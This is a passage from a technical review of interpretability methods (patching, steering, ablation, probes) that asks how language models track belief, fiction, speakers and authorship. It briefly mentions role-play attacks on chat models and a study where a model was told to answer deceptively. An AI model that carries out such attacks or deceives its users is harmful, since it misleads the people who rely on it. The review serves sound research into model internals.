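| A pointer to the first drink | Beer |

Patching layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", while patching layers after 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to replace the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56.

The answer "beer" required information from both runs. The donor story contains no beer, and the base run would have answered "coffee" without the patch. The donor run supplied the position, "first", and the base story supplied the drink in that position. If the patch had copied content at those layers, the answer would have been "tea", as it was at later layers. The patch also can't have carried only the names from the question, because Carla's cup contains coffee in the base story.

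One weakness is that beer is the only other drink in the base story, so a patch that made the model reject its original choice, without pointing anywhere, would also tend to produce "beer". Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) raise a similar concern about their own patches in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*: with two candidates, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a bias in where the model attends. However, Prakash and colleagues report the same lookbacks in Qwen2.5 14B with three characters, containers and drinks, where rejecting one drink still leaves two.

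The effect also appeared in BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. The base and donor prompts came from unrelated stories, with the answers "almond milk" and "thrilling plot" respectively. Patching layers 33 to 51 changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the other option in the base story. However, the directions that carried the pointer in BigToM differed considerably from those in the two-character stories. The model seems to use the same kind of pointer in both but store it differently, so a direction found in one set of stories may not work in another.

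### Tracing the ordering IDs back through the story

Further patches tested where the pointer comes from. In one, the donor story has the same characters, containers and drinks as the base story, but its two sentences are in reverse order. The patch replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the donor story, so any effect had to come from the words' context. In layers 33 to 38, the patch changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "beer", which would be expected if each drink's token stores ordering IDs and the patch swaps them.

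Another test swapped the ordering IDs at the character and container tokens. The swap alone should not change the answer, because the address and the pointer are both copies of those IDs and would still match. The answer did mostly stay the same. When the researchers also held the activations at the drinks fixed, the address kept its old value and the pointer led to the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34. Simple damage to the characters' activations would not explain why the patch worked only when the addresses stayed fixed.

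| Layers | Where | What the patches indicate |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The IDs of the character, the container and the drink |
| 34–52 | Last token | The ID of the right drink |
| After 56 | Last token | The word for the drink |

A third lookback deals with what the characters can see. Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he knows what is in her cup. The researchers took a story where he can't see her, so the answer is "unknown", and patched in activations from a story where he can. In layers 10 to 23, patching the sentence about visibility made the model answer as if Bob knew what was in the cup. Patching the question and the tokens after it had this effect only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but the two together did.

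The gap is consistent with a lookback, since changing only the address or only the pointer leaves a mismatch. It is less clear what the model retrieves once the two match. Preliminary tests suggest that it retrieves the ordering ID of the character whom Bob can see, but stories with two characters were not enough to settle this. None of the models tested could reliably answer the visibility questions in stories with three characters.

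### Why order of mention is not fictional level

These experiments show in unusual detail how a model finds the correct answer for each character. But Bob and Carla are at the same fictional level of the same story, and the narrator is the only speaker. Their beliefs differ only because they have seen different things.

The ordering IDs also follow the order of mention, so a patch that carried a pointer to "the second material" could change "stone" to "wooden" without transferring any information about fiction. Models may not look up information by order alone, since *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a pointer that originates from an entity itself.

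### Patches that select a belief or a painting

The patches in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) come closer to moving a frame. In a typical base prompt, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. If the prompt then continues "The cup is", models usually answer "red". In the donor prompt, someone believes a different object is a third colour, such as green. The researchers patched the last token only along eight directions they had trained to switch the answer between belief and reality.

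The patched model always answered "blue", the colour that matches Anna's belief. If the patch had carried over the donor's colour, the answer would have been "green". A donor prompt about reality had the opposite effect on questions about belief. This happened in three model families, with 90 test prompts for each, and the donor's colour never appeared as the answer.

The order of mention can't explain the result, because the researchers randomised whether the belief or the reality came first, so a pointer to the first colour would have been right only about half the time. The patch seems to carry an instruction to read the believed value, and Anna's belief is the only one available. That is closer to moving a frame than to moving an entity or an answer, although the frames here are belief and reality rather than different speakers or stories.

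By contrast, directions trained at the colour token to change answers about belief also changed answers about reality, with 87–95% of their original effect in the main tests. These directions therefore carry the colour and not its frame. A probe at the same token could still identify the frame perfectly in the one model where the researchers tried it.

In one less successful check, adding a belief to a question already about belief partly disrupted the Qwen models' answers, when it should have left them unchanged. The researchers attribute this to donor activations that don't quite fit the base text. They also trained the directions to produce the switch, and such training can find directions that work but that the model doesn't normally use.

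*One mechanism for many mental spaces* extends the method to paintings, films, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. One prompt says a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. In Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, patching in activations from a donor prompt about a painting with another colour switched the answer to the base prompt's own painted colour. The models answered with the donor's colour at most 13% of the time.

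Directions trained on one kind of frame also worked on others. On a scale where 0 is the result of random patches and 1 is the best possible result, transfer averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in three small models. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the rest, which matters here because paintings are the training frame closest to fiction.

Such transfer may not mean that the model has a general record of frames. Every prompt contained one real value and one alternative, so a signal meaning "use the alternative" would work for a dream, a belief or a painting without identifying which of these the prompt described.

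Sahin and colleagues found a signal much like this in Qwen2.5 14B. They patched the outputs of single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, rather than whole activations. In the donor story, a food truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has left. In the base story, Alice watches the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. She would look for it on Elm Avenue in both stories, so a patch that copied the donor story's answer would change nothing. But patching certain heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, pushed the model towards "Juniper Lane", where Alice would look if her belief in the base story were out of date.

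Many of the same heads had this effect when the question was about an old photograph, or about a Python list copied before the original changed. Shifting the heads' outputs in a direction taken from the photograph prompts also changed answers about beliefs, slightly more than a direction taken from the belief prompts did.

In the stories, an outdated belief always points to the place mentioned first, so an ordering ID would also explain the result. In the Python prompts, order could be varied separately from whether a copy was outdated or current, and the heads' outputs matched that difference much more closely than they matched position. This comparison is correlational, but together with the patches it suggests that the heads carry a signal that something differs from the present state of the world.

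With only two levels, a signal that means "different from reality" might be enough, because the model could treat Mara's journey as the world and her tale as the departure from it. If the user also mentioned a real iron bridge, the signal would not be enough, because it would apply to both the stone bridge and the wooden one.

Steele and colleagues provide some evidence of more specific records in nested frames, such as a painting of a photograph. The directions that selected the nested picture's colour had almost no effect on which colour was selected for the other picture, and vice versa. The same held for a painting inside someone's belief. However, the researchers trained each set of directions to separate a nested frame from the simpler one, which makes the directions more likely to differ. They leave open whether the model builds the nested frame out of separate parts, as it might if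 it recorded "story" and "inside a story" independently.

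## Steering and ablation aimed at the speaker

A patch can only insert an activation that the model produced on some other text. In steering, the experimenter chooses a direction and a strength, so the result may be a state that no text would produce. This makes it easier to change what the model writes, though the effect is harder to interpret.

### Adding a direction and removing one

The usual method adds a vector to the residual stream while the model reads or writes:

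$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. Researchers often compute $v$ as a difference in means, which is the average activation in one condition minus the average in another. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) applies this to speakers. For each of many dialogues, a model writes one reflection from the user's perspective and one from the assistant's, and the vector is the average difference between the activations at the first token of each reply:

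$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d}\big[h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{assistant})\big]$$

Both reflections concern the same dialogue, so its subject matter largely cancels out. Any other consistent difference between a user's reflection and an assistant's stays in the vector, including the style in which the model is about to write.

Ablation removes a direction instead. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies the choice between human languages, uses the formula

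$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

where $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $\mu$ is the average activation. If $d = (0, 1)$, $\mu = (1, 3)$ and $h = (2, 5)$, the new activation is (2, 3). Every token now has the average value along $d$, so later layers can't use that direction to tell one token from another. A simpler version leaves out $\mu$ and sets the value to zero. In this example that gives (2, 0), which may be an unusual activation in its own right.

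Adding a vector along a direction tests whether that direction can change the model's behaviour, and removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The behaviour may stay the same after removal if the model also stores the information elsewhere.

### Dose curves and random directions

The effect of steering depends heavily on its strength. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) steered the voice in which chat models deny having an inner life, as in "I'm just an AI". The steering vector was the average activation in responses with such a disclaimer minus the average in responses without one, taken at the middle layer of each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Without steering, 54% of the responses contained a disclaimer.

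| Strength $\alpha$ | Disclaimers, vector added | Disclaimers, vector subtracted | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 77% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Subtraction at a strength of 6 eliminated disclaimers because the model had stopped writing coherent text. Someone who tested only that setting could mistake this for successful suppression. A useful dose curve therefore covers both addition and subtraction and reports the share of broken output.

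The standard control is a random vector of the same length, which is almost perpendicular to the vector under study and so shows the effect of size alone. Maczan's random vector had little effect in Llama and Gemma but lowered the disclaimer rate in Qwen 2.5 7B by 25 percentage points. Subtracting the real vector lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, from 40% to 30%. For Qwen, only the rise to 70% from adding the vector is good evidence that the direction matters.

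### What a change of speaker would involve

Suppose Mara is talking to the innkeeper and the model is about to write her next line. A researcher adds a vector meant to make the innkeeper speak instead. A real change of speaker would alter several things at once, while a change of style would alter only one.

| | If the speaker changes | If only the style changes |
|---|---|---|
| "I" and "my" | Refer to the innkeeper | Still refer to Mara |
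| What the speaker knows | What the rooms cost, but not what happened on the road | What happened on the road, but not what the rooms cost |
| "You" | Refers to Mara | Still refers to the innkeeper |
| Manner of speaking | The innkeeper's | The innkeeper's |

The cleanest test would use two characters who talk alike, such as sisters from the same village, so that style could not explain the result. The steering vector should also leave the facts of the story unchanged. If it made an innkeeper speak but also turned a stone bridge into a wooden one, it would have changed the fictional level as well as the speaker.

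Maczan's vector doesn't meet these criteria. It changes how the assistant describes itself, but the assistant is still the one answering the user. The tags that mark turns in a chat also affect these self-descriptions. Across eight models, disclaimers fell from 53% to 36% when Maczan left the tags out, and claims of felt experience rose from 1% to 15%. Without the tags, adding the vector brought disclaimers back to at least their usual level in the three steered models. The vector therefore reproduced one effect of the assistant's tags, but not the assistant role itself.

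Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, came closer to changing the speaker. They had three open models play up to 275 roles, and computed the axis by subtracting the average activation across those roles from the average in the models' ordinary replies. Unsteered models often keep their own identity when given a professional role. Qwen 3 32B, told that it was a debugger and asked for its name, answered "Qwen". When steered away from the Assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steered the same way in the role of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

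"I" now referred to a new character with a past, but the prompt had already set that role, and the vector only made the model more likely to adopt it fully. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose. The axis measures how far the model is from its default persona, and that single number can't identify which of several hundred characters is speaking. It is still useful for safety, since limiting how far activations could move from the Assistant end cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on standard tests.

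### Levers and variables

Even a vector that met every criterion in the table might not be the model's own way of keeping track of the speaker. Imagine a model in which a number $p$ is +1 when Mara speaks and −1 when the innkeeper does. Another number, $q$, is always 0 in ordinary text. A later layer computes

$$s = p + 2q$$

and the model writes as Mara if $s$ is positive and as the innkeeper if it is negative. On Mara's turn, subtracting 1 from $q$ gives $s = -1$. The innkeeper now speaks, with his own knowledge and his own "I", because all of that depends on $s$. Yet $q$ has never recorded who was speaking.

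Here $q$ is a *lever* that an experimenter can use to change the behaviour, while $p$ is a *variable* that the model uses, since it differs between speakers in ordinary text and the difference affects the output. Steering alone doesn't separate them, because subtracting 2 from $p$ has the same effect on $s$ as subtracting 1 from $q$. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem in a similar way. The activation depends on the prompt and on a hidden variable such as a persona, and steering adds a vector meant to imitate a change in that variable.

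Other measurements can distinguish $p$ from $q$. A probe on ordinary text would show that $p$ varies with the speaker and $q$ doesn't. Replacing $p$ with its average would remove the model's information about whose turn it was, while replacing $q$ with its average would have no effect. A vector is more likely to be a lever if it works only at several times the difference that normally separates two speakers. A vector's effect can also depend on the context. The truth direction that Lampinen and colleagues steered had opposite effects before and after a long conversation.

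### Assistant, personas and story characters

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find speaker features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits each activation into a few *features* from a large learned set. Each feature has a direction, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

The researchers tested Gemma-3-4B in three settings. In the Assistant setting, it replied to users who expressed emotions. In Roleplay, it received much the same messages, but the system prompt gave it the role of a janitor, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In Story, the user asked for a story in which a character expressed an emotion. The researchers recorded features in an early, a middle and a late layer, at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I".

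A feature that fires in every Roleplay prompt might only be responding to the words "You are". The researchers therefore changed this to "You're" or "Respond as", and also reworded the story request. As a harder test, they gave the model the opening of a story to continue, with no request. For the tokens between turns, they kept features that stayed active in at least 40% of samples under each variation. They set aside story features that passed with reworded requests but failed with continuations, which were about 60% of all the features found only in stories. These checks, two other filters and a steering test left 225 of the 31,357 features in the middle layer.

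The steering test used 12 prompts and pushed each feature up and down by twice its peak activation. Another language model described the changes, and its judgements matched a human annotator's 92% of the time. Four early features made the model speak as the Assistant. When told to play a character, for instance, it would comment on how it might play the part. Other features gave the personas the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or reassurance.

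Danilov and colleagues conclude that personas keep a core of the Assistant that story characters lack. Features for the Assistant's habits fired in 82% of Assistant samples on average and in 57% of Roleplay samples. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, fired at least 99.5% of the time for the Assistant and for every persona. In stories, features for the Assistant's habits and identity fired in at most 2.2% of samples, apart from one early feature for being an AI. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, at 74%, 56% and at most 0.1%.

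The comparison has a confound. In the Assistant and Roleplay settings, the user has just told the speaker how they feel, and comforting them would be natural for a teacher or even a talking dog. The user who asks for a story has shared no feelings. Some of the core may therefore come from replying to an emotional user, whoever is replying. Stories in which one character comforts another would test this. The confound doesn't explain everything, because a late feature for being Google's Gemma model also fired in 11–68% of samples for each persona, and comforting a user as a dog wouldn't obviously activate it.

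### A request for fiction and the fiction itself

Danilov and colleagues also found features that seem to distinguish speaking as a character, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode, from describing one from outside. They first found two in Gemma, then looked for a counterpart in Llama. The table gives the share of samples in which each feature fired at least once.

| Feature | Assistant | Jane | Other personas | Requested stories | Continued stories |
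|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4360 | 7.7% | 98.3% | 90.8–100% | 100% | 20.5% |
| Gemma, 133 | 4.3% | 45.0% | 97.5–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, 101460 | 0% | 99.8% | 99.9–100% | 100% | 85.8% |

Feature 4360 follows requests for a story more closely than it follows fiction. All columns but the last are consistent with a marker of fiction, but the feature fired only 20.5% of the time in stories whose first lines the user supplied (last column), and those stories are just as fictional.

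Feature 133 persists in continued stories, but the evidence fits a feature for style better than one for the speaker's identity. If the feature meant "someone other than the Assistant is speaking", it should fire as reliably for Jane as for Poppy. It fires less reliably for Jane, whose manner is the closest of the personas to the Assistant's. It also fired in 23% of ordinary Assistant replies to messages expressing stress, and the model sometimes became theatrical when it did.

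The Llama feature has neither weakness, which makes it the best candidate of the three. However, steering it changed only the speaker's manner. When the prompt described an elven archivist called Lyra, the model spoke as Lyra whether the feature was pushed up or down. Pushing it up made her say she was "honored to serve" in the library's hallowed halls, and pushing it down made her sound like a consultant in information management.

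In a small follow-up with 12 emotional conversations and no assigned role, the same feature's activation rose from zero to its usual role-play level by the fourth turn. In three of these conversations, the model showed none of the usual theatrical behaviour and only repeated safety refusals. The feature can apparently become active while the speaker is still recognisably the Assistant.

Of 50 random vectors in the early layer, 36 passed the study's test for a consistent effect on the output, so passing it means little. The kind of effect matters more, because real features made the Assistant appear or gave a persona its traits, and no random vector at any layer did either.

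These effects still don't show that the model normally uses the features in this way. A feature's activation is never negative, but downward steering subtracts twice its peak value even when the feature is already off, which puts the model in a state it wouldn't reach on its own. The researchers preferred steering to ablation because removing a single feature had rarely changed the behaviour in a preliminary check. They attribute this to information being spread over several features and tokens, which is plausible. But although steering these features can change the behaviour, the researchers haven't shown that the model depends on any one of them.

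### Making a model claim authorship

A model can also attribute a passage to a speaker when asked afterwards who wrote it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) published early work on steering this judgement in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They gave the model texts that either it or a person had written and asked whether it was the author. The model assigned "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the matching human text in 52–66% of cases, depending on the dataset. The base model, which hadn't been trained for chat, did so in about 50% of cases.

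The researchers built the vector from 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly, averaging the difference in activations just before its answer. They then removed the parts that simply favoured words such as "Yes", "A" or "I". At the best layers and strengths, adding the vector made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any, whoever the author was. Asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the steered model replied, "I think that I wrote this!" At layer 16, strengths of 3 to 6 worked best, and at a strength of 10 the model claimed only about 80% of human texts.

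Projecting the vector out at layer 16 cut the model's claims of authorship by 50–60%, from about half of all texts to under 30%. It had no effect on unrelated yes-or-no tasks, so the model hadn't just become less agreeable. The model evidently uses this direction when it claims authorship, which steering alone couldn't show. But claims fell for both its own texts and human ones, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the direction to work out whether it wrote a text.

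In a separate test, Ackerman and Panickssery changed only the activations at the words of the passage. Adding the vector there made the model more likely to claim it had written the passage, even though they did not edit the activations at the token where it answered. This is close to changing which speaker the model attributes a passage to, and resembles an experimental version of the error in which Anthropic's coding agent credited the user with a message the user hadn't written.

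Removing the vector from the passage had a much smaller effect. It made the model less confident of the correct answer in 56–58% of cases, where 50% would mean no effect. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated the opposite direction were unpleasant or highly technical. The vector may mark text that sounds like a chat model, a style this model shares with many others.

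### Later work on self-recognition

Models seem to have better evidence of authorship than their answers show. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder trained a linear classifier on activations from Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish the model's one- or two-sentence news summaries from human ones. Without access to the original article, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.992. Ackerman and Panickssery's model scored 61% on similar BBC summaries when asked directly. The gap is wide, although the two studies used different versions of Llama and a trained classifier can use any difference between the model's summaries and the human ones.

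The same study used steering to sign text. The researchers added a different random vector to each of two copies of the model. A classifier could later use the activations of a model reading a text to tell which copy had written it, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99%. The vectors had no meaning, so a vector can leave a clear trace in a text, and in that model's activations, without representing a speaker.

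In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) found a direction that strongly affects authorship claims in Llama 3.1 70B. The direction was derived from activations sorted by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Before steering, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Steering towards low entropy raised both to about 0.99, and steering towards high entropy lowered both to about 0.05. Steering thus erased the difference between the two kinds of text, which a record of authorship ought to preserve.

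Unexpectedly, steering also worked when G. applied it only to the tokens before the summary, raising the probability that the model claimed to have written a human text from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary never made the model claim a human text, and strong steering in either direction made it deny writing its own. The steered direction may control how readily the model claims whatever comes next, rather than mark a particular passage as its own.

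G.'s prompting experiments better show what a successful speaker vector would do. G. asked the same model to judge authorship as the Assistant and as 22 characters, including a pirate and a dragon. As the Assistant, the model gave the pirate's texts only a 0.05 probability of being its own. Each character's texts got their highest score from that same character, 0.78 on average, so the persona affects which texts the model claims as its own. The match was far from exact, since the pirate gave the dragon's texts 0.97. Still, a vector that turned the Assistant into the pirate should raise the probability the model gives to the pirate's texts and lower the probability it gives to the Assistant's.

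Models may have no single record of "my words" for a steering vector to change. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report that chat models are more certain about what comes next when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. An internal signal of how surprising the latest token was partly controls this certainty. The model relies on a different mechanism when someone else writes the start of its reply and then asks whether the model wrote it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that in such cases a model may compare the text with what it had intended to write.

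### Pointing attention at a speaker

Steering can also change where a model looks. An attention bias adds a number $b_j$ to each earlier token's score $s_j$ before the softmax turns the scores into weights $a_j$:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j + b_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k + b_k)}$$

Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, biased the attention of audio models to make them describe a chosen speaker. Six people read aloud in turn in a 33.5-second recording, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. Without this bias, three models described the right person on 6–16% of trials, slightly worse than guessing. Das then chose the 100 attention heads in each model, under a tenth of the total, whose attention to the audio changed most with the question. He added a bias to their attention of $+B$ during the target speaker's segment, $-B$ during the other five and zero elsewhere. With a very large $B$,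 the models described the chosen speaker on 90.7–99.0% of trials.

The second column of the table shows these results. For the third column, Das ranked heads in a text-only model using six written passages, then applied the bias to the heads in the same positions in the audio model. The last two columns come from a smaller set of recordings.

| Model | Heads chosen using audio | Heads chosen using text | One random set of 100 |
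|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.3% | 95.0% | 12.5% |
| Ultravox | 99.0% | 85.0% | 45.0% |
| SALMONN | 90.7% | 80.8% | 15.0% |

The transfer from text suggests that the audio models reuse their text models' existing mechanism for finding a passage. The top 100 heads for audio and the top 100 for text had 66–74 heads in common, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Das is cautious about what this overlap explains, because random sets of the same size drawn from the top 100 audio heads steered nearly as well as the shared heads, and better in SALMONN.

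The random controls also varied widely. Das drew ten more random sets of 100 heads for Ultravox, matched to the chosen set in heads per layer, and their success rates ranged from 0.7% to 66.3%. All ten were well below the chosen set's 99.0%, so the main result holds. But if the effect had been smaller, comparing against a single random set could have reversed the conclusion.

In Ultravox's dose curve, success had already reached 98.7% at an attention bias of $B = 5$. A bias this strong has side effects. Suppose, for example, that a head starts with 2% of its attention on the target and half on the opening token, where unused attention often goes.

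| Where attention goes | No bias | $B = 2$ | $B = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speaker | 2.0% | 14.2% | 77.1% |
| Other five speakers | 10.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Text of the prompt | 38.0% | 36.5% | 9.9% |
| Opening token | 50.0% | 48.0% | 13.0% |

At $B = 2$, most of the attention the target gains comes from the other speakers. They received only 10% of the attention before the edit, so at $B = 5$ nearly all of the gain must come from elsewhere. Das measured the same shift in Ultravox, where the other speakers supplied 82% of the target's gain at $B = 2$ but only 17% at $B = 5$. The rest came from the prompt and the opening token. At $B = 5$, the strength that works, the edit therefore does much more than redirect attention from one speaker to another.

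More importantly, the experimenter chooses exactly which stretch of audio the heads attend to, so the model doesn't have to locate the fourth speaker or detect that the voice has changed. The result shows a route by which the content of a chosen segment reaches the answer, and it would be the same if the model stored no record of speakers. Each person also speaks in only one segment, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of speaker from that of position. A recording in which one person returned later would distinguish them if a single question about that person made the heads attend to both segments without any added bias. The edit also doesn't change who is talking to the user, since the assistant gives the description throughout.

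### Removing narrative features

Ablation can also test features related to stories. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that become more active the more a text reads as a narrative. They rated this quality, *narrativity*, from 1 to 5 by averaging scores for three things: characters who act and experience things, a clear sequence of events, and a vivid world. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total, had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings.

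Setting these features to zero made Llama worse at predicting text, especially more narrative text (the damage had a correlation of 0.84 with narrativity, against 0.04 for random features). Llama's own writing also became less like a story, and its rating for characters fell by 1.53 points, compared with 0.06 when the same number of random features were removed. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of outputs without knowing which was which, and in 78 pairs they judged the output with random features removed to be more narrative. Llama's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short English story fell by 6.4 percentage points more than in the random control, while its accuracy on elementary science questions hardly differed.

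This ablation is better evidence than steering that the model uses these features, because it removed ones that were active in ordinary text. The random control is weak because it matched the number of features but not their layers or how strongly they fired. Most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on any given text, so removing a random set may have little effect. Surface cues may also explain part of the result, since automatic descriptions of some of the narrative features mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences.

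When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, for example, Llama normally wrote in the first person about swerving into a pothole. Without the features most closely tied to characters, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and then gave instructions, with neither an "I" nor any other character as narrator.

Narrativity is also different from fictional level. A memoir can be highly narrative and entirely true, and an encyclopedia entry about an invented country can be fictional with hardly any narrative. Mara's journey and her tale would both score high on narrativity, so removing narrativity features should make both less vivid. Without features for fictional level, the model could still tell both stories well, but it would confuse the stone bridge with the wooden one.

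## Why decoding and intervention can disagree

Probes and interventions can disagree in either direction. A probe may perfectly identify Mara's tale from activations that have no effect on the model's answer. Patching may also change the answer from "stone" to "wooden" at a token where a probe does barely better than chance.

Decoding and intervention can disagree partly because of the model's architecture. After the last attention layer, information can no longer move from an earlier word, such as "wooden", to the token where the model answers. A probe at that point could still identify the fictional level of every word in the story, but patching the activations at earlier words could not change the answer.

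### Both mismatches in one model

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both mismatches in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares and treats each square as a token. They trained a 12-layer model to count up to ten black shapes, which it did without error. The model answers from an extra token, CLS, that gathers information from the whole image. They trained linear probes to read the count from each kind of token, and patched activations between images with different numbers of shapes.

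| Tokens | Probe's accuracy on the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, middle layers | Low | Changes it |
| Objects, final layers | Over 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | About 90% | None |

Patching CLS changed the answer only in the final layers.

The first row is the surprising one. Suppose one image contains a square, and another contains the same square and a rectangle. When Huang and Chang replaced the square's activation in the first image with its activation from the second, the model's count rose from one to two. The square's token must have held some information about the rest of the image, which the probes mostly missed.

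The probe had to tell ten counts apart, while the patch only had to move the model from one to two. When the donor image contained three objects, patching in the rectangle's token raised the count from one to two but never to three. These tokens seem to hold a rough signal that there are more objects, which is enough to change an answer but too imprecise for the probe's task.

Timing probably explains the result for CLS. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing information from the object tokens into CLS in the middle layers. A count patched into CLS there would then be partly overwritten, no matter how important CLS became later.

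### Truth directions with and without an effect

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a truth probe uses with those that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to be deceptive and had it label factual statements "True" or "False". On the same activations, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers ranked the sparse autoencoder features at one layer by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and then by how much a small change in the feature would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

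Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The difference between shared and probe-only features narrowed when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

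Further ablations, averaged over five runs, show that the model uses at least some of the information the probe found, although the paper's title suggests that it doesn't.

| Ablated | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
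| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features in the second row came from the probe alone, but they were selected partly by how strongly each one activates. Alignment with the probe's direction doesn't measure activation strength, so a feature can align closely and still barely activate on the text in question.

It is less clear that the influential features represent whether a statement is true. In a test with 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710, and the intervention changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the model losing evidence that the statements were true, but the result would be much the same if the features simply favoured the word "True".

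*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a sharper disagreement between decoding and intervention. The researchers found a general direction that separated true from false in facts, definitions, logic, ethics, well-known fiction and several kinds of lying. After removing the shared directions, they found others that separated true from false for only one kind of truth. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering with the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

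These effects are small. Since $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$ and $e^{-0.07} \approx 0.93$, the odds of the correct answer rose by about 5% in one case and fell by about 7% in the other. The test also favoured directions learned from factual statements. The general direction also had to cover answers that flatter the user, and the direction specific to flattering answers lowered the odds even more.

The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. Similarly, a probe trained on folk tales, dreams and stage plays might find a single "fiction" direction that combines representations the model uses separately.

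### Roles, constraints and tests

"The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same words but reverse the roles. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether three models represent these roles in a "workspace", a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words. The paper uses probes, steering and ablation, and its results show how these methods can disagree.

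A linear probe at the last token of the sentence read a person's role from the full residual stream with 97.5–98.9% accuracy. Accuracy from the workspace was only 57–59%, slightly lower than from a random subspace of the same size. But the high scores come from pairs of people that were also in the training data. When the researchers held out a whole pair, such as the driver and the passenger, accuracy from the full stream fell to 28% at the last token, well below chance, and was 59–64% at the word for the person. The probe may therefore have learned how each particular pair is represented rather than a general record of who did what.

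The steering experiment used a direction built from the changes that most increased one person's logit relative to the other's. Steering Gemma 3 12B along this direction moved its answer towards or away from that person by nearly one unit of log-odds, while a random direction had almost no effect. If steering had changed the recorded role, its effect should have depended on the role the person already had. But the effect depended on that role no more than it did when steering along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. Steering seems to have changed how likely the model was to answer with a particular name, without changing its record of who did the treating.

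In Gemma 3 27B, the workspace mattered for roles even though probes had found almost no information about roles there. Ablating the ten most active workspace directions at the person's word cut accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while the model could still match people to professions 92% of the time. Ablating a random subspace caused almost no damage specific to roles. Ablating the workspace directions at the end of the sentence had no effect.

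Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage. Gemma 3 12B got worse at roles but also at the comparison task, so the damage may not have been specific to roles. The positive result in one model shows only that the test can work in that model, not that the null results in the others are genuine, as Dawlah and colleagues argue. Qwen's null result is convincing because the workspace edit changed its activations about five times as much as the random edit did and still caused no extra harm.

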